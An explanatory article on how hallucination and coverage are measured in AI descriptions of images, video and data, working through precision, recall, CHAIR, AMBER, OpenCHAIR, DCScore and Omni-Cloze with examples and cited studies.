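# Detail and Accuracy in AI Descriptions of Images, Documents and Data

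## What makes a description detailed, and what makes it grounded?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs to blind and low-vision readers, to help interpret medical scans and to put charts and tables into words. In each case the model describes a *source*, which may be an image, a video, a document or a set of data. A good description includes most of what matters in the source and nothing the source doesn't support. It is difficult to do both at once.

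### One photograph, three captions

Suppose a photograph shows a living room. A beagle is asleep on a green sofa. A red ball lies on the bare floor in front of it, and a side table next to the sofa holds a mug and two books. Here are three possible captions:

- Short and safe: "A dog on a sofa."
- Long and accurate: "A beagle is asleep on a green sofa. A red ball lies on the floor, and a side table next to the sofa holds a mug."
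- Long with invented details: "A beagle is asleep on a green sofa, tired from its walk. A red ball lies on the floor beside a pair of slippers, and a side table next to the sofa holds a mug of coffee."

To compare them, split each caption into *claims*. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own.

| Claim | Does the photograph support it? | Short | Long, accurate | Long, invented |
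|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | yes | stated | stated | stated |
| The dog is a beagle | yes | omitted | stated | stated |
| It is asleep | yes | omitted | stated | stated |
| It is on a sofa | yes | stated | stated | stated |
| The sofa is green | yes | omitted | stated | stated |
| A ball lies on the floor | yes | omitted | stated | stated |
| The ball is red | yes | omitted | stated | stated |
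| A side table stands next to the sofa | yes | omitted | stated | stated |
| A mug is on the table | yes | omitted | stated | stated |
| Two books are on the table | yes | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| The dog has been for a walk | no | – | – | stated |
| Slippers lie by the ball | no | – | – | stated |
| The mug contains coffee | no | – | – | stated |

A claim is *grounded* when the source supports it. A claim about the source that the source does not support is a *hallucination*, even if it is plausible. Nothing in the photograph shows that the beagle has been for a walk or that the mug contains coffee, so both claims are hallucinations, though they may be true. An *omission* is something in the source that the description leaves out but a good description would mention, such as the two books.

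Two fractions summarise the table:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims made}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant facts mentioned}}{\text{relevant facts in the source}}$$

Many papers call coverage *recall*. The short caption has a precision of 2/2 and a coverage of 2/10, the accurate long one 9/9 and 9/10, and the embellished one 9/12 and 9/10. Researchers often combine the two numbers into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.33, 0.95 and 0.82 for the three captions.

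Either fraction is misleading on its own. Precision gives the short caption and the accurate long one the same perfect score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which checks explanations of motor-racing strategy against race data, points out that a model can get perfect precision by stating one safe fact. Coverage gives both long captions the same 90%, even though one makes a false claim about slippers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against treating a coverage test as a hallucination test, because omitting an object is not a false claim, and wordy models would seem to hallucinate less just because they name more things.

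The numbers also depend on choices made before counting starts. I could have counted "beagle" as one claim instead of two, or added the floorboards to the list of relevant facts. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary, takes its list of relevant facts from a single expert source per position, so a commentary that follows a different but sound line of play earns no credit for it. Another choice is how to treat unverifiable claims. Of the embellished caption's twelve claims, only the one about the slippers is an error if errors must contradict the photograph, but three are errors if every unsupported claim counts.

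### Longer, more specific, more complete

*Specificity* is how many possibilities a claim rules out. "A beagle" is more specific than "a dog" because it rules out poodles. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) extends the idea to whole descriptions, which are more specific when they are true of fewer possible images. For example, "an albacore" is more specific than "a fish" because it is true of only some of the pictures that show a fish.

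Specificity and coverage overlap but are different. Changing "dog" to "beagle" refines an existing claim, while mentioning a mug adds another object. Both changes narrow the range of photographs that fit the description. A more specific description isn't necessarily more relevant. Mentioning a red roof in the background may narrow the range more than mentioning the person in front, regardless of which one the reader cares about. A false detail also narrows the range, but it excludes the real photograph.

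A long description is not necessarily detailed or grounded. One photograph in the study by Kapur and colleagues had the human caption "There are three girls playing a video game together." The researchers had a model pad this caption to 23 words without adding information. They also had it merge five human captions of the photograph into a 19-word version, which adds that the girls are young, sit side by side and are using a Nintendo Wii with wheels. Thirty participants compared padded and merged captions of matched length and preferred the merged ones. The researchers had told them that a long description can contain less information than a short one, so the result may overstate how readily people notice padding unprompted.

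Models pad their descriptions without being asked to. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided captions from six models into quarters and compared each sentence with claims drawn from a detailed human description. About 10% of the content in the first quarter neither agreed nor conflicted with any claim, compared with 28% in the last quarter. A typical example is "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". Some of the 28% may be correct detail that the human writer left out, rather than filler.

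A caption can also be made much shorter and lose almost no information. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026) retrained a captioning model and measured coverage by having a *judge model*, which scores other models' output, answer questions about each image from the caption alone. Average length fell from 347 words to 114, coverage stayed at 60%, and precision rose from 78.8% to 84.9%. For one photograph of a wooden sign, three systems wrote captions of 340, 133 and 123 words, and the judge answered the same 20 of 23 questions correctly from each. Nearly a third of the longest caption was a closing summary. Several of the short captions printed in the paper break off mid-sentence, so an output limit probably accounts for some of the reduction in length, but if so, the missing text held few answers to the judge's questions.

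### How a model writes a caption

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the image into a set of numerical features. The language model takes these features together with the user's prompt and writes the caption one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) writes the step as

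$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_{<t}$ everything written so far and $\theta$ the model's learned parameters. The new token then joins $y_{<t}$ and influences every later step.

This formula doesn't guarantee that the next word depends on the image. After "a side table next to the sofa holds a mug of", the word "coffee" is likely whatever the photograph shows, because it often follows "a mug of" in training text. *Watch Closely* (2025) identifies two sources of error. The encoder can misrepresent a local detail, and the words already written can bias the next word towards a familiar phrase.

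Researchers can measure that pull by running the same step with and without the image. *Revisit What You See* (2025) finds that objects in the picture receive more probability on average than invented ones when the image is present, and less when it is removed. They also receive less at the steps where hallucinations occur, even with the image present.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured how the image's influence changed over the course of a caption. The influence dropped sharply after about the first fifth, and the rate of invented objects was about ten times higher after that point. This result comes from 100 samples and one small open model from 2023, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and is partly to be expected, since captions tend to open with the most obvious objects. Their second test is better evidence. They asked the model to name any element of the image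 in one word or phrase, so that no earlier caption text could interfere, and used the probability of each object to tell real objects from invented ones. A real object scored higher than an invented one in 85% of pairs, compared with 69% when they used the probabilities from inside the caption.

Expectations can also come from the picture itself. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images, one normal and one showing a familiar subject with the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models to count the parts. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered images, 77% gave the usual number. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a generic word like "animal" made almost no difference, so recognising the rabbit in the image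 was apparently enough to prompt the answer "two". Recent commercial models also do poorly on the altered images. Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on them, compared with 96.9% on the normal ones. The main test ran with reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four open models added only 3.8 points.

Models can describe visual details even when they have no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt in more than 60% of cases. A confident, specific description is therefore poor evidence that the model used the image at all.

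### Errors against the source and errors about the world

A claim is grounded when its source supports it, whether or not the claim is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model writes 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a model can also be faithful to a misleading source and factually wrong.

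The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of error, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happened. In machine translation it first meant output unrelated to the source text, and it later spread to false statements in general. In the paper's example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. The paper proposes that every evaluation specify what counts as the truth and which source takes priority when two conflict.

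In their document example, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed expectations and that its shares fell 8%. They check three claims in a model's summary. The revenue figure is correct, but the claims that the company exceeded expectations and that its chief executive praised a strong performance are false. The summary also omits the fall in the share price, which a reader might have most wanted to know.

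The existing terminology is little help because "extrinsic" has two meanings. *HalluLens* (2025) uses "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the input and "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data, whereas an earlier and widely used scheme applied "extrinsic" to anything the source could not verify. A description should be checked against its source. Some methods for deciding when a model should withhold an answer come from work on questions answered from memory, where answers are checked against facts about the world. Before these methods can be used for a photograph or a table, they need to check the output against that source instead.

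### Moving along the curve and improving it

Any system can raise its precision by leaving things out. Suppose the model behind the embellished caption assigns a confidence to each of its twelve claims and keeps only those above a threshold. A strict threshold might remove the false claims about the walk, the slippers and the coffee, but also the correct claim about the dog's breed. Precision would rise from 75% to 100%, and coverage would fall from 90% to 80%. Leaving out a claim because of uncertainty is a form of *abstention*, which also includes declining to answer at all. The share of the draft's claims that the model keeps, here 8 of 12, is the *retention*. Many papers also call this "coverage", which is confusing because "A dog on a sofa" can retain all of its claims and still cover only a fifth of the photograph. The threshold is easiest to interpret when the confidences are *calibrated*,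 meaning that claims given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Varying the threshold traces out a *trade-off curve*, the set of precision and coverage pairs that one system can reach. The threshold sets how cautious the system is, and so where it sits on the curve. To reach higher precision at the same coverage, the system has to get better at separating true claims from false ones.

A falling hallucination rate does not show whether a model's descriptions have become better grounded or less detailed. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, use the term "risk suppression" for a reduction in errors that comes from making fewer claims instead of from better grounding. The goal is to produce fewer errors and more content than the original model, but most of the methods they tested improved one at the expense of the other.

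Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of a reduction in hallucination comes from naming fewer objects. Lee took versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other groups had retrained to hallucinate less, and made the original model end its captions earlier until its coverage, the share of the objects present that it named, matched that of each retrained version. In one version, RLAIF-V, the share of object mentions that were wrong (measured with CHAIR, a standard metric) had fallen from 14.4% to 3.4%, while coverage had fallen from 80.5% to 68.4%. At that lower coverage, the original model's error rate was about 7.7%. Stopping early therefore reproduced 61% of the gain without retraining, and the remaining 4.3 points are an improvement at equal coverage. Across three retrained versions and two sets of images, early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain.

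Some systems have a separate control for each effect. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), the setting $w$ trades coverage for precision, while raising $k$ brings the whole trade-off curve closer to the ideal of high coverage and high precision.

Even so, a curve describes only one way of being cautious. Lee's curve comes from early stopping alone, and he found that prompting the original model for a short answer produced fewer errors at the same coverage. A method that beats one curve may therefore still be no better than some other simple form of caution that nobody has tried.

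## How does CHAIR measure hallucination, and what does it miss?

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is a metric that counts the objects a caption mentions that aren't in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for models that wrote one short sentence per photograph. Researchers now use it on models that write whole paragraphs, which causes some of its problems.

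### How CHAIR counts objects

CHAIR uses photographs from COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday scenes. Annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds in these photographs, such as dogs, benches and laptops, and wrote at least five captions for each photograph. Scoring a new caption takes four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and make each word singular.
2. Use a synonym list to map words to the 80 kinds of object. "Player" becomes "person", for instance. Two-word names get special treatment, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.
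3. List the objects in the photograph. An object is on the list if annotators outlined it or if any of the human captions mentions it.
4. Count every object that is in the caption but not on the list as a hallucination.

The synonym list is meant to prevent false alarms. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the example of a human caption that mentions only a "puppy". Without the list, CHAIR would count a model's correct use of "dog" as a hallucination.

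Step 3 combines object outlines with human captions because each has gaps. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which caption writers also call "tables". Caption writers, in turn, leave out many of the objects they can see. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, they got hallucination rates that were too high.

CHAIR has two versions, a per-object rate and a per-caption rate:

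$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The "s" in CHAIRs stands for "sentence", because a caption in 2018 was a single sentence. Recent papers that test longer captions, such as *VIGOR* (2026), define CHAIRs per caption.

In the original study, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the model. Nearly all the models invented dining tables more than any other object, often after words like "sitting" or "on top of". The standard metrics of the time, which compared a caption with human ones, didn't reliably penalise invented objects. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87 on one such metric, CIDEr, although there was no bench. "A woman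 is talking on a cell phone" scored only 0.54. Training a model to maximise CIDEr could therefore make hallucination worse. It raised one model's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### Why CHAIR needs a measure of coverage

CHAIR does not penalize captions for omitting objects. Rohrbach and colleagues reasoned that captions are summaries, which nobody expects to list everything. They suggested that other metrics should measure missed objects.

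Suppose an image contains a dog, a frisbee, a person, a bench and a car. Caption A names the dog and the frisbee. Caption B names the dog, the frisbee, the person and the bench, and also a chair that isn't there.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 2 | 5 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0 | 1 |
| CHAIRi | 0 | 1/5 |
| Precision (1 − CHAIRi) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Coverage | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

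Caption A has the better CHAIR score, even though it misses three of the five objects. F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and coverage $R$, reverses the order:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so perfect precision can't make up for poor coverage. F1 treats the two as equally important, which may not suit every reader. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses a more general version with an adjustable weight $\beta$:

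$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ below 1 gives precision more weight. In this example, caption A scores higher only if $\beta$ is below about 0.45, which roughly means treating precision as more than twice as important as coverage. That could be reasonable for a blind reader who would rather miss a bench than walk towards a chair that isn't there. Using CHAIR alone is much more extreme, because it gives coverage no weight.

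A caption that names no objects can't contain a hallucinated one. For this reason, *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* reports recall and caption length alongside CHAIR, and *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports F1 with both CHAIR rates. Recall is a more useful check than caption length, since a model can lengthen a caption with padding.

### Why the per-caption rate rises with length

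CHAIRs penalises detail in a second way. Suppose a model gets each object mention wrong with probability $p$, and the errors are independent. A caption with $n$ mentions is free of errors with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected per-caption rate is

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Mentions per caption | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |

The model's error rate per mention is 5% in every row. To name 20 objects and keep CHAIRs at 23%, it would need to lower that rate to about 1.3%.

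Real errors are not independent. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that one hallucination can lead to another, such as an invented dog followed by an invented frisbee. When errors cluster like this, CHAIRs still rises, but more slowly than the formula predicts, because more captions contain no hallucinations.

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* shows the effect in Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model from Meta. Adding instructions to the prompt to be accurate and avoid assumptions made the model's captions about 75% longer. CHAIRi rose only from 5.8% to 6.1%, while CHAIRs rose from 20.5% to 25.2%. Someone who looked only at CHAIRs might conclude that asking for accuracy had made the model noticeably less accurate.

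The limit on caption length matters for the same reason, and a CHAIRs score at 64 tokens isn't comparable with one at 512. *SAGE* (2026) describes a common setup in which a model is asked to describe each of 500 random COCO images in detail, with a limit of 256 or 512 tokens per caption. *VIGOR* uses limits of 64 and 512.

Per-caption rates can also exaggerate the link between hallucination and coverage. Fazli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIRs and object recall when they compared methods for reducing hallucination. Some of that correlation arises because a method that makes a model name fewer objects will lower both numbers, even if the error rate per object stays the same.

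### AMBER's paired scores

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AMBER, a benchmark that measures coverage alongside hallucination. They collected 1,004 images that they expected models not to have trained on. Annotators listed all the visible objects in each image, including background such as the floor. Their lists cover 337 kinds of object, about four times as many as COCO's.

The model under test gets the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its response and discards any that aren't on the benchmark's overall object list, such as "picture" or "distance". If $M$ is the set of objects that remain and $G$ is the set that annotators found in the image, then

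$$\text{CHAIR} = 1-\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|G|}$$

A third score, Hal, is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object, so it corresponds to CHAIRs. For each image, annotators listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate. A fourth score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that appear on this list.

Two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested show why it helps to have several scores:

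| Model | CHAIR (per object) | Hal (per response) | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 57.2% |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, made fewer errors per object and covered more of each image than the open model CogVLM, but more of its responses contained an error. Ranking the two models only by Hal, the share of responses with an error, would put CogVLM first, which is the wrong order for most purposes.

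AMBER's headline number, the AMBER Score, leaves out Cover, the benchmark's measure of coverage. It averages 1 − CHAIR with an F1 score for how well a model answers a separate set of yes/no questions about the images. Qwen-VL came second of the nine models on the AMBER Score despite having the lowest coverage, at 49.4%.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that AMBER's CHAIR and COCO's CHAIRi also combine captions differently. AMBER computes a rate for each response and averages the rates, while CHAIRi on COCO pools the mentions from all captions and computes one rate. For captions A and B above, averaging gives 10% and pooling gives 1/7, or 14%. Pooling gives more weight to captions that name many objects.

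### What the object list leaves out

CHAIR can only detect a hallucinated object if it is one of the 80 kinds on the COCO list. The embellished caption of the sleeping beagle included an invented walk, a pair of slippers and some coffee, which were also made up. None of these is on the list, so CHAIR would miss all three.

*Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which a model named scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat, but CHAIR checked only the scissors. CHAIR's object list also lacks common objects such as shoes and guitars.

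The synonym list also hides errors. It groups geese and ducks under "bird", so CHAIR doesn't count an error when a model calls a goose a duck. "Man" and "child" both count as "person". If a child is playing the drums and the caption reads "A man playing the guitar", the CHAIR score is perfect, because "man" matches the child and "guitar" isn't on the list. Because CHAIR ignores differences within a category, it scores "beagle" the same as "dog", whether the dog is a beagle or a poodle.

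CHAIR also ignores attributes and relations, so "a blue ball on the table" scores the same as "a red ball on the floor." AMBER tests these, but only through its yes/no questions. An evaluator has to score a free description claim by claim to check them there.

### Correct details that CHAIR marks as wrong

The errors described so far make a caption look better than it is, but CHAIR can also wrongly flag objects that are in the image or that the caption never claimed were there. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran CHAIR on LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 random COCO images and checked the flagged hallucinations by hand. More than 55% of the flags were unjustified.

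They found two main causes. The first is that CHAIR matches words without regard to what the sentence means. One caption mentioned seats for passengers to sit and wait in, and CHAIR counted a passenger as present. Another caption said there were no cars, and CHAIR counted a hallucinated car. It also counted an orange in "orange juice" and a bowl in "toilet bowl". AMBER's noun extraction has the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may treat the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object.

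The second cause is that the human captions are incomplete. They often omit parts of objects, such as a laptop's keyboard, small things, such as a distant traffic light, and background furniture, such as tables. CHAIR can count a correct mention of one of these as a hallucination.

Both problems get worse as captions become more detailed. Longer captions contain more decorative phrases and mention more of the small objects that annotators skipped. CHAIR's false alarms therefore fall more heavily on models that describe more.

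I would treat the 55% as a rough figure. It comes from one model, and the researchers were arguing for their own replacement metrics. They also describe CHAIR's ground truth as human captions. If their version left out the outlined objects, it would have produced more false alarms, an effect Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018. Still, the correction could be large. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* measured a CHAIRi of about 15% for LLaVA-1.5. If 55% of those flags were also false, the true rate for COCO objects would be under 7%, plus any hallucinations CHAIR missed.

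### OpenCHAIR

Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR to avoid CHAIR's fixed object list. They had a language model, Llama 2, write captions in the style of COCO but with more unusual objects, such as a corkscrew or a wheelchair. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made one picture from each caption. After removing the 3% of image-caption pairs that didn't match well, they had about 5,000 images with 2,400 kinds of object.

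To score a captioning model, OpenCHAIR extracts the concrete nouns from the model's caption. For each noun, it gives a language model the sentence used to generate the image and asks whether an image described by that sentence contains the object. The hallucination rate is the number of "no" answers divided by the total of "yes" and "no" answers. OpenCHAIR ignores "unsure" answers, which make up less than 2% of all answers. Because a language model does the matching, OpenCHAIR needs no synonym list, and the man with the guitar counts as two hallucinations.

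The researchers checked both metrics by hand on short captions from four models. These are the totals across the four:

| | CHAIR | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions checked | 1,712 | 1,712 |
| Real hallucinations | 45 | 199 |
| Real hallucinations flagged | 31 | 197 |
| Correct objects flagged | 8 | 167 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 21% | 46% |

OpenCHAIR caught almost every hallucination, while CHAIR missed nearly a third of those among the objects it checks. But almost half of the objects OpenCHAIR flagged as hallucinations were real. The paper's main comparison uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on real objects and the accuracy on hallucinated ones. OpenCHAIR scores at least 0.93 for every model, while CHAIR scores 0.77 to 0.90. OpenCHAIR's 167 false alarms barely affect its balanced accuracy because they make up only 11% of the real objects.

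They matter much more for the hallucination rate. OpenCHAIR would give a rate of 21% for these mentions, when the true rate was about 12%. CHAIR would give 2.3%, close to the true 2.6% for its own sample, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. They probably don't cancel out for long captions. Only 21% of CHAIR's flags were wrong on these short captions, while Feng and colleagues found that 55% were wrong on LLaVA-1.5's more detailed ones.

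OpenCHAIR produces false alarms because its ground truth is a single sentence per image. If the sentence is "A dragon stands near a wall", the image generator may well add clouds or grass, and a model that mentions them is wrongly counted as hallucinating. This would probably happen more often with paragraph-length descriptions than with the short captions in this test. Researchers still run OpenCHAIR on current captioning methods, as in *AdaIAT* (2026).

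*ALOHa* (2024) describes another metric without a fixed object list. It also uses a language model to extract the objects from a caption, but it compares them with an object detector's output as well as with human captions, so an object that the human writers left out can still count as correct. The metric detected 13.6% more of the hallucinated objects than CHAIR did on a hand-labelled set of COCO captions, and 30.8% more on nocaps, a dataset with many objects outside COCO's 80 kinds.

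## How can a long description be scored claim by claim?

CHAIR checks only objects. To check the colours, positions, counts and actions in a long description as well, evaluators score it claim by claim, in three steps:

1. Split the description into claims. A language model usually does this.
2. Check each claim against the image, against a *reference description*, or against both. A reference description is a trusted account of the same image, usually by a person.
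3. Compute precision and coverage separately.

### How each step can fail

The number of claims in a sentence depends on how finely the scorer splits it. In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested their own metric by having a model insert errors into correct captions. One insertion was "A small red ball is rolling near the cat." This is one false claim if left whole, but five if split thoroughly: there is a ball, it is small, it is red, it is rolling and it is near the cat. If the rest of the caption makes 20 correct claims, precision is 20/21 (95%) with the sentence left whole and 20/25 (80%) with it split.

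Coarse splitting can also turn correct details into errors. If an image shows a mug without coffee, scoring "a mug of coffee is on the table" as one claim marks the mug wrong along with the coffee. Each claim has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "it is asleep" without knowing what "it" is, so the splitter has to rewrite it as "the beagle is asleep".

The judge model also makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues took captions that people had written for DOCCI, a dataset of long, careful image descriptions, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, split them into claims and check each one. GPT-4o had both the image and a second human description to check against, but the captions scored only 62.8 out of 100 for factuality. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images. A caption with no errors can therefore score about 63 on this scale.

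The metric is more useful for comparisons. The score fell to 52.3 when the captions included an invented object, 51.9 when they had wrong spatial relations, and 60.9 when about three words gave wrong attributes. CIDEr, the older metric that compares wording, gave the captions with wrong spatial relations slightly higher scores than the correct ones.

A different problem, already seen with CHAIR and OpenCHAIR, is that references leave out things that are in the image. Suppose the reference for the photograph of the sleeping beagle is "A beagle is asleep on a green sofa, and a red ball lies on the floor." It contains seven of the ten relevant facts. The accurate long caption makes nine true claims, but the reference lacks two of them, the side table and the mug. An evaluator who had only the reference would put the caption's precision at 7/9, or 78%.

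Lee and colleagues show that this can badly distort a comparison. They tested FActScore, a metric that checks claims against a reference alone, on captions from two models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments of which caption was more factual (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). When they added captions written by people, the correlation fell to 0.18, because FActScore gave low scores to human captions that contained no hallucinations. Their own metric, which uses both the image and the reference, fell only from 0.70 to 0.61. They attribute FActScore's drop to differences in style between the human captions and the references, but differences in which details the writers mentioned would have the same effect.

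When a description makes a claim that the reference lacks, an evaluator can count the claim as false, check it against the image, or ignore it. DCScore and the metric from Lee and colleagues check it against the image, while Omni-Cloze ignores it.

### DCScore: credit for details the reference lacks

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, split captions into what they call primitive information units, the smallest pieces of information that make sense alone. Scoring takes three steps:

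1. A language model splits the caption into a set of units $P$. Human experts have already split the reference into a set $O$.
2. A language model finds the units in $P$ that the reference states or implies. These form the overlap $Q$.
3. GPT-4o looks at the image and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each unit in $P$ is correct. The correct ones form the set $P_{true}$.

Precision and recall are then

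$$s_p = \frac{|P_{true}|}{|P|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{true}\setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{true}\setminus Q|}$$

where $P_{true}\setminus Q$ is the set of correct units that the reference lacks.

For the accurate beagle caption, $P_{true}$ has nine units. Seven match the reference and two don't, so precision is 9/9 and recall is (7 + 2)/(7 + 2), or 100%. The side table and the mug now count for the caption instead of against it. Recall is still too high, because neither the caption nor the reference mentions the two books.

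Crediting extra details lets a model make up for missing the main subject by listing trivial details, because the formula treats every true unit as equally important. A caption that stated only two of the seven reference facts would have a recall of 2/7, or 29%. If it also listed 20 true but trivial details, such as the grain of each floorboard, its recall would rise to 22/27, or 81%.

Splitting can distort recall too. The experts might record "a beagle" as one unit, while the language model records two, "a dog" and "the dog is a beagle". The formula as written counts matches in the model's list, so finer splitting can raise recall without adding information.

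DCScore computes F1 from precision and recall twice, once for all units and once for descriptive units only, and averages the two results. Units that don't directly describe the image, such as inferences about its context, count only in the first F1.

DeCapBench applies the metric to 400 images from ImageInWords, a dataset of very detailed descriptions that people wrote with help from machine drafts. GPT-4o scored 53.4 out of 100 and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.5. GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have raised its score. The top score, 55.7, went to a small model that Ye and colleagues had trained with similar claim checks as a reward.

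### Answering questions from the caption alone

Lee and colleagues measure precision, which they call factuality, as the share of a caption's claims that GPT-4o labels true. They measure coverage without comparing lists of claims, reasoning that if a caption contains everything in an image, someone who has read only the caption should be able to answer any question about the image.

GPT-4o wrote more than 50 questions for each of 400 ImageInWords images. After software removed duplicates, people deleted or repaired questions that were ambiguous, flawed or answerable from common knowledge, and marked the correct answers. This left 19,899 multiple-choice questions. Questions about a photograph of a decorated living room range from the photo's probable location to the kind of ornaments hanging on a triangular decoration on the table. A language model that can't see the image answers the questions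 from the caption, and its accuracy is the coverage score.

Scoring a caption with questions avoids having to match its claims to a reference, and padding doesn't raise the score. But the questions reflect someone's choice of what matters, so a caption gets no credit for a true detail they don't cover.

The score also doesn't show why an answer was wrong. If the question is about the colour of the ball, "A dog on a sofa" loses a point because it doesn't mention a ball, and a caption with a blue ball loses the same point because the colour is wrong.

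Guessing could also be a problem, since random answers to questions with at most four options would score at least 25%. The answering model evidently doesn't always guess, because captions from the model Idefics2-8B scored only 13.4%.

### Blanks with a "Not Given" option

*Omni-Captioner* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Omni-Cloze, which tests descriptions of short videos with sound and separates omissions from errors. It has 2,320 clips, each with a detailed passage containing 30 blanks. The options for each blank are the correct answer, three plausible wrong answers and "Not Given".

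The model under test describes the clip without seeing the passage. A language model then fills in all 30 blanks from that description, and is told to choose "Not Given" for any detail the description doesn't mention. For a blank about the colour of the beagle's ball, a description that omits the ball leads to "Not Given", and one that says the ball is blue leads to a wrong answer.

Each blank therefore has one of three outcomes, and the three rates add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The last column below shows wrong answers as a share of all answers other than "Not Given".

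| Model | Correct | Not given | Wrong | Wrong, among blanks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Captioner-7B | 56.4% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 51.1% | 5.2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16.6% | 80.9% | 2.5% | 13% |
| video-SALMONN-13B | 3.3% | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28% |

Ma and colleagues call the "wrong" column the hallucination rate. Of the four models, video-SALMONN-13B has the lowest rate, but only because its descriptions address fewer than 5% of the blanks, and they are wrong on more than a quarter of those. Omni-Captioner, which Ma and colleagues trained, has the highest hallucination rate and by far the most correct answers. It may have an advantage because its training data and the test passages come from the same pipeline and video collection.

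Omni-Cloze doesn't check content outside the blanks. If a caption of the beagle photograph mentions a pair of slippers that isn't there, no blank will cover them, so the score won't drop. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they can't simply penalise every detail in a caption that is missing from the passage, because some of those details may really be in the clip.

### Agreement with human ratings

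| Score | What people judged | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore | Quality of a caption | 500 captions | 0.66 |
| DeCapBench | Which of two captions is better | 13 models | 0.90 |
| Factuality (Lee and colleagues) | Which of two captions is more factual | Caption pairs for up to 100 images | 0.70 |
| Omni-Cloze accuracy | Which of two captions is more detailed | 7 models | 0.91 |

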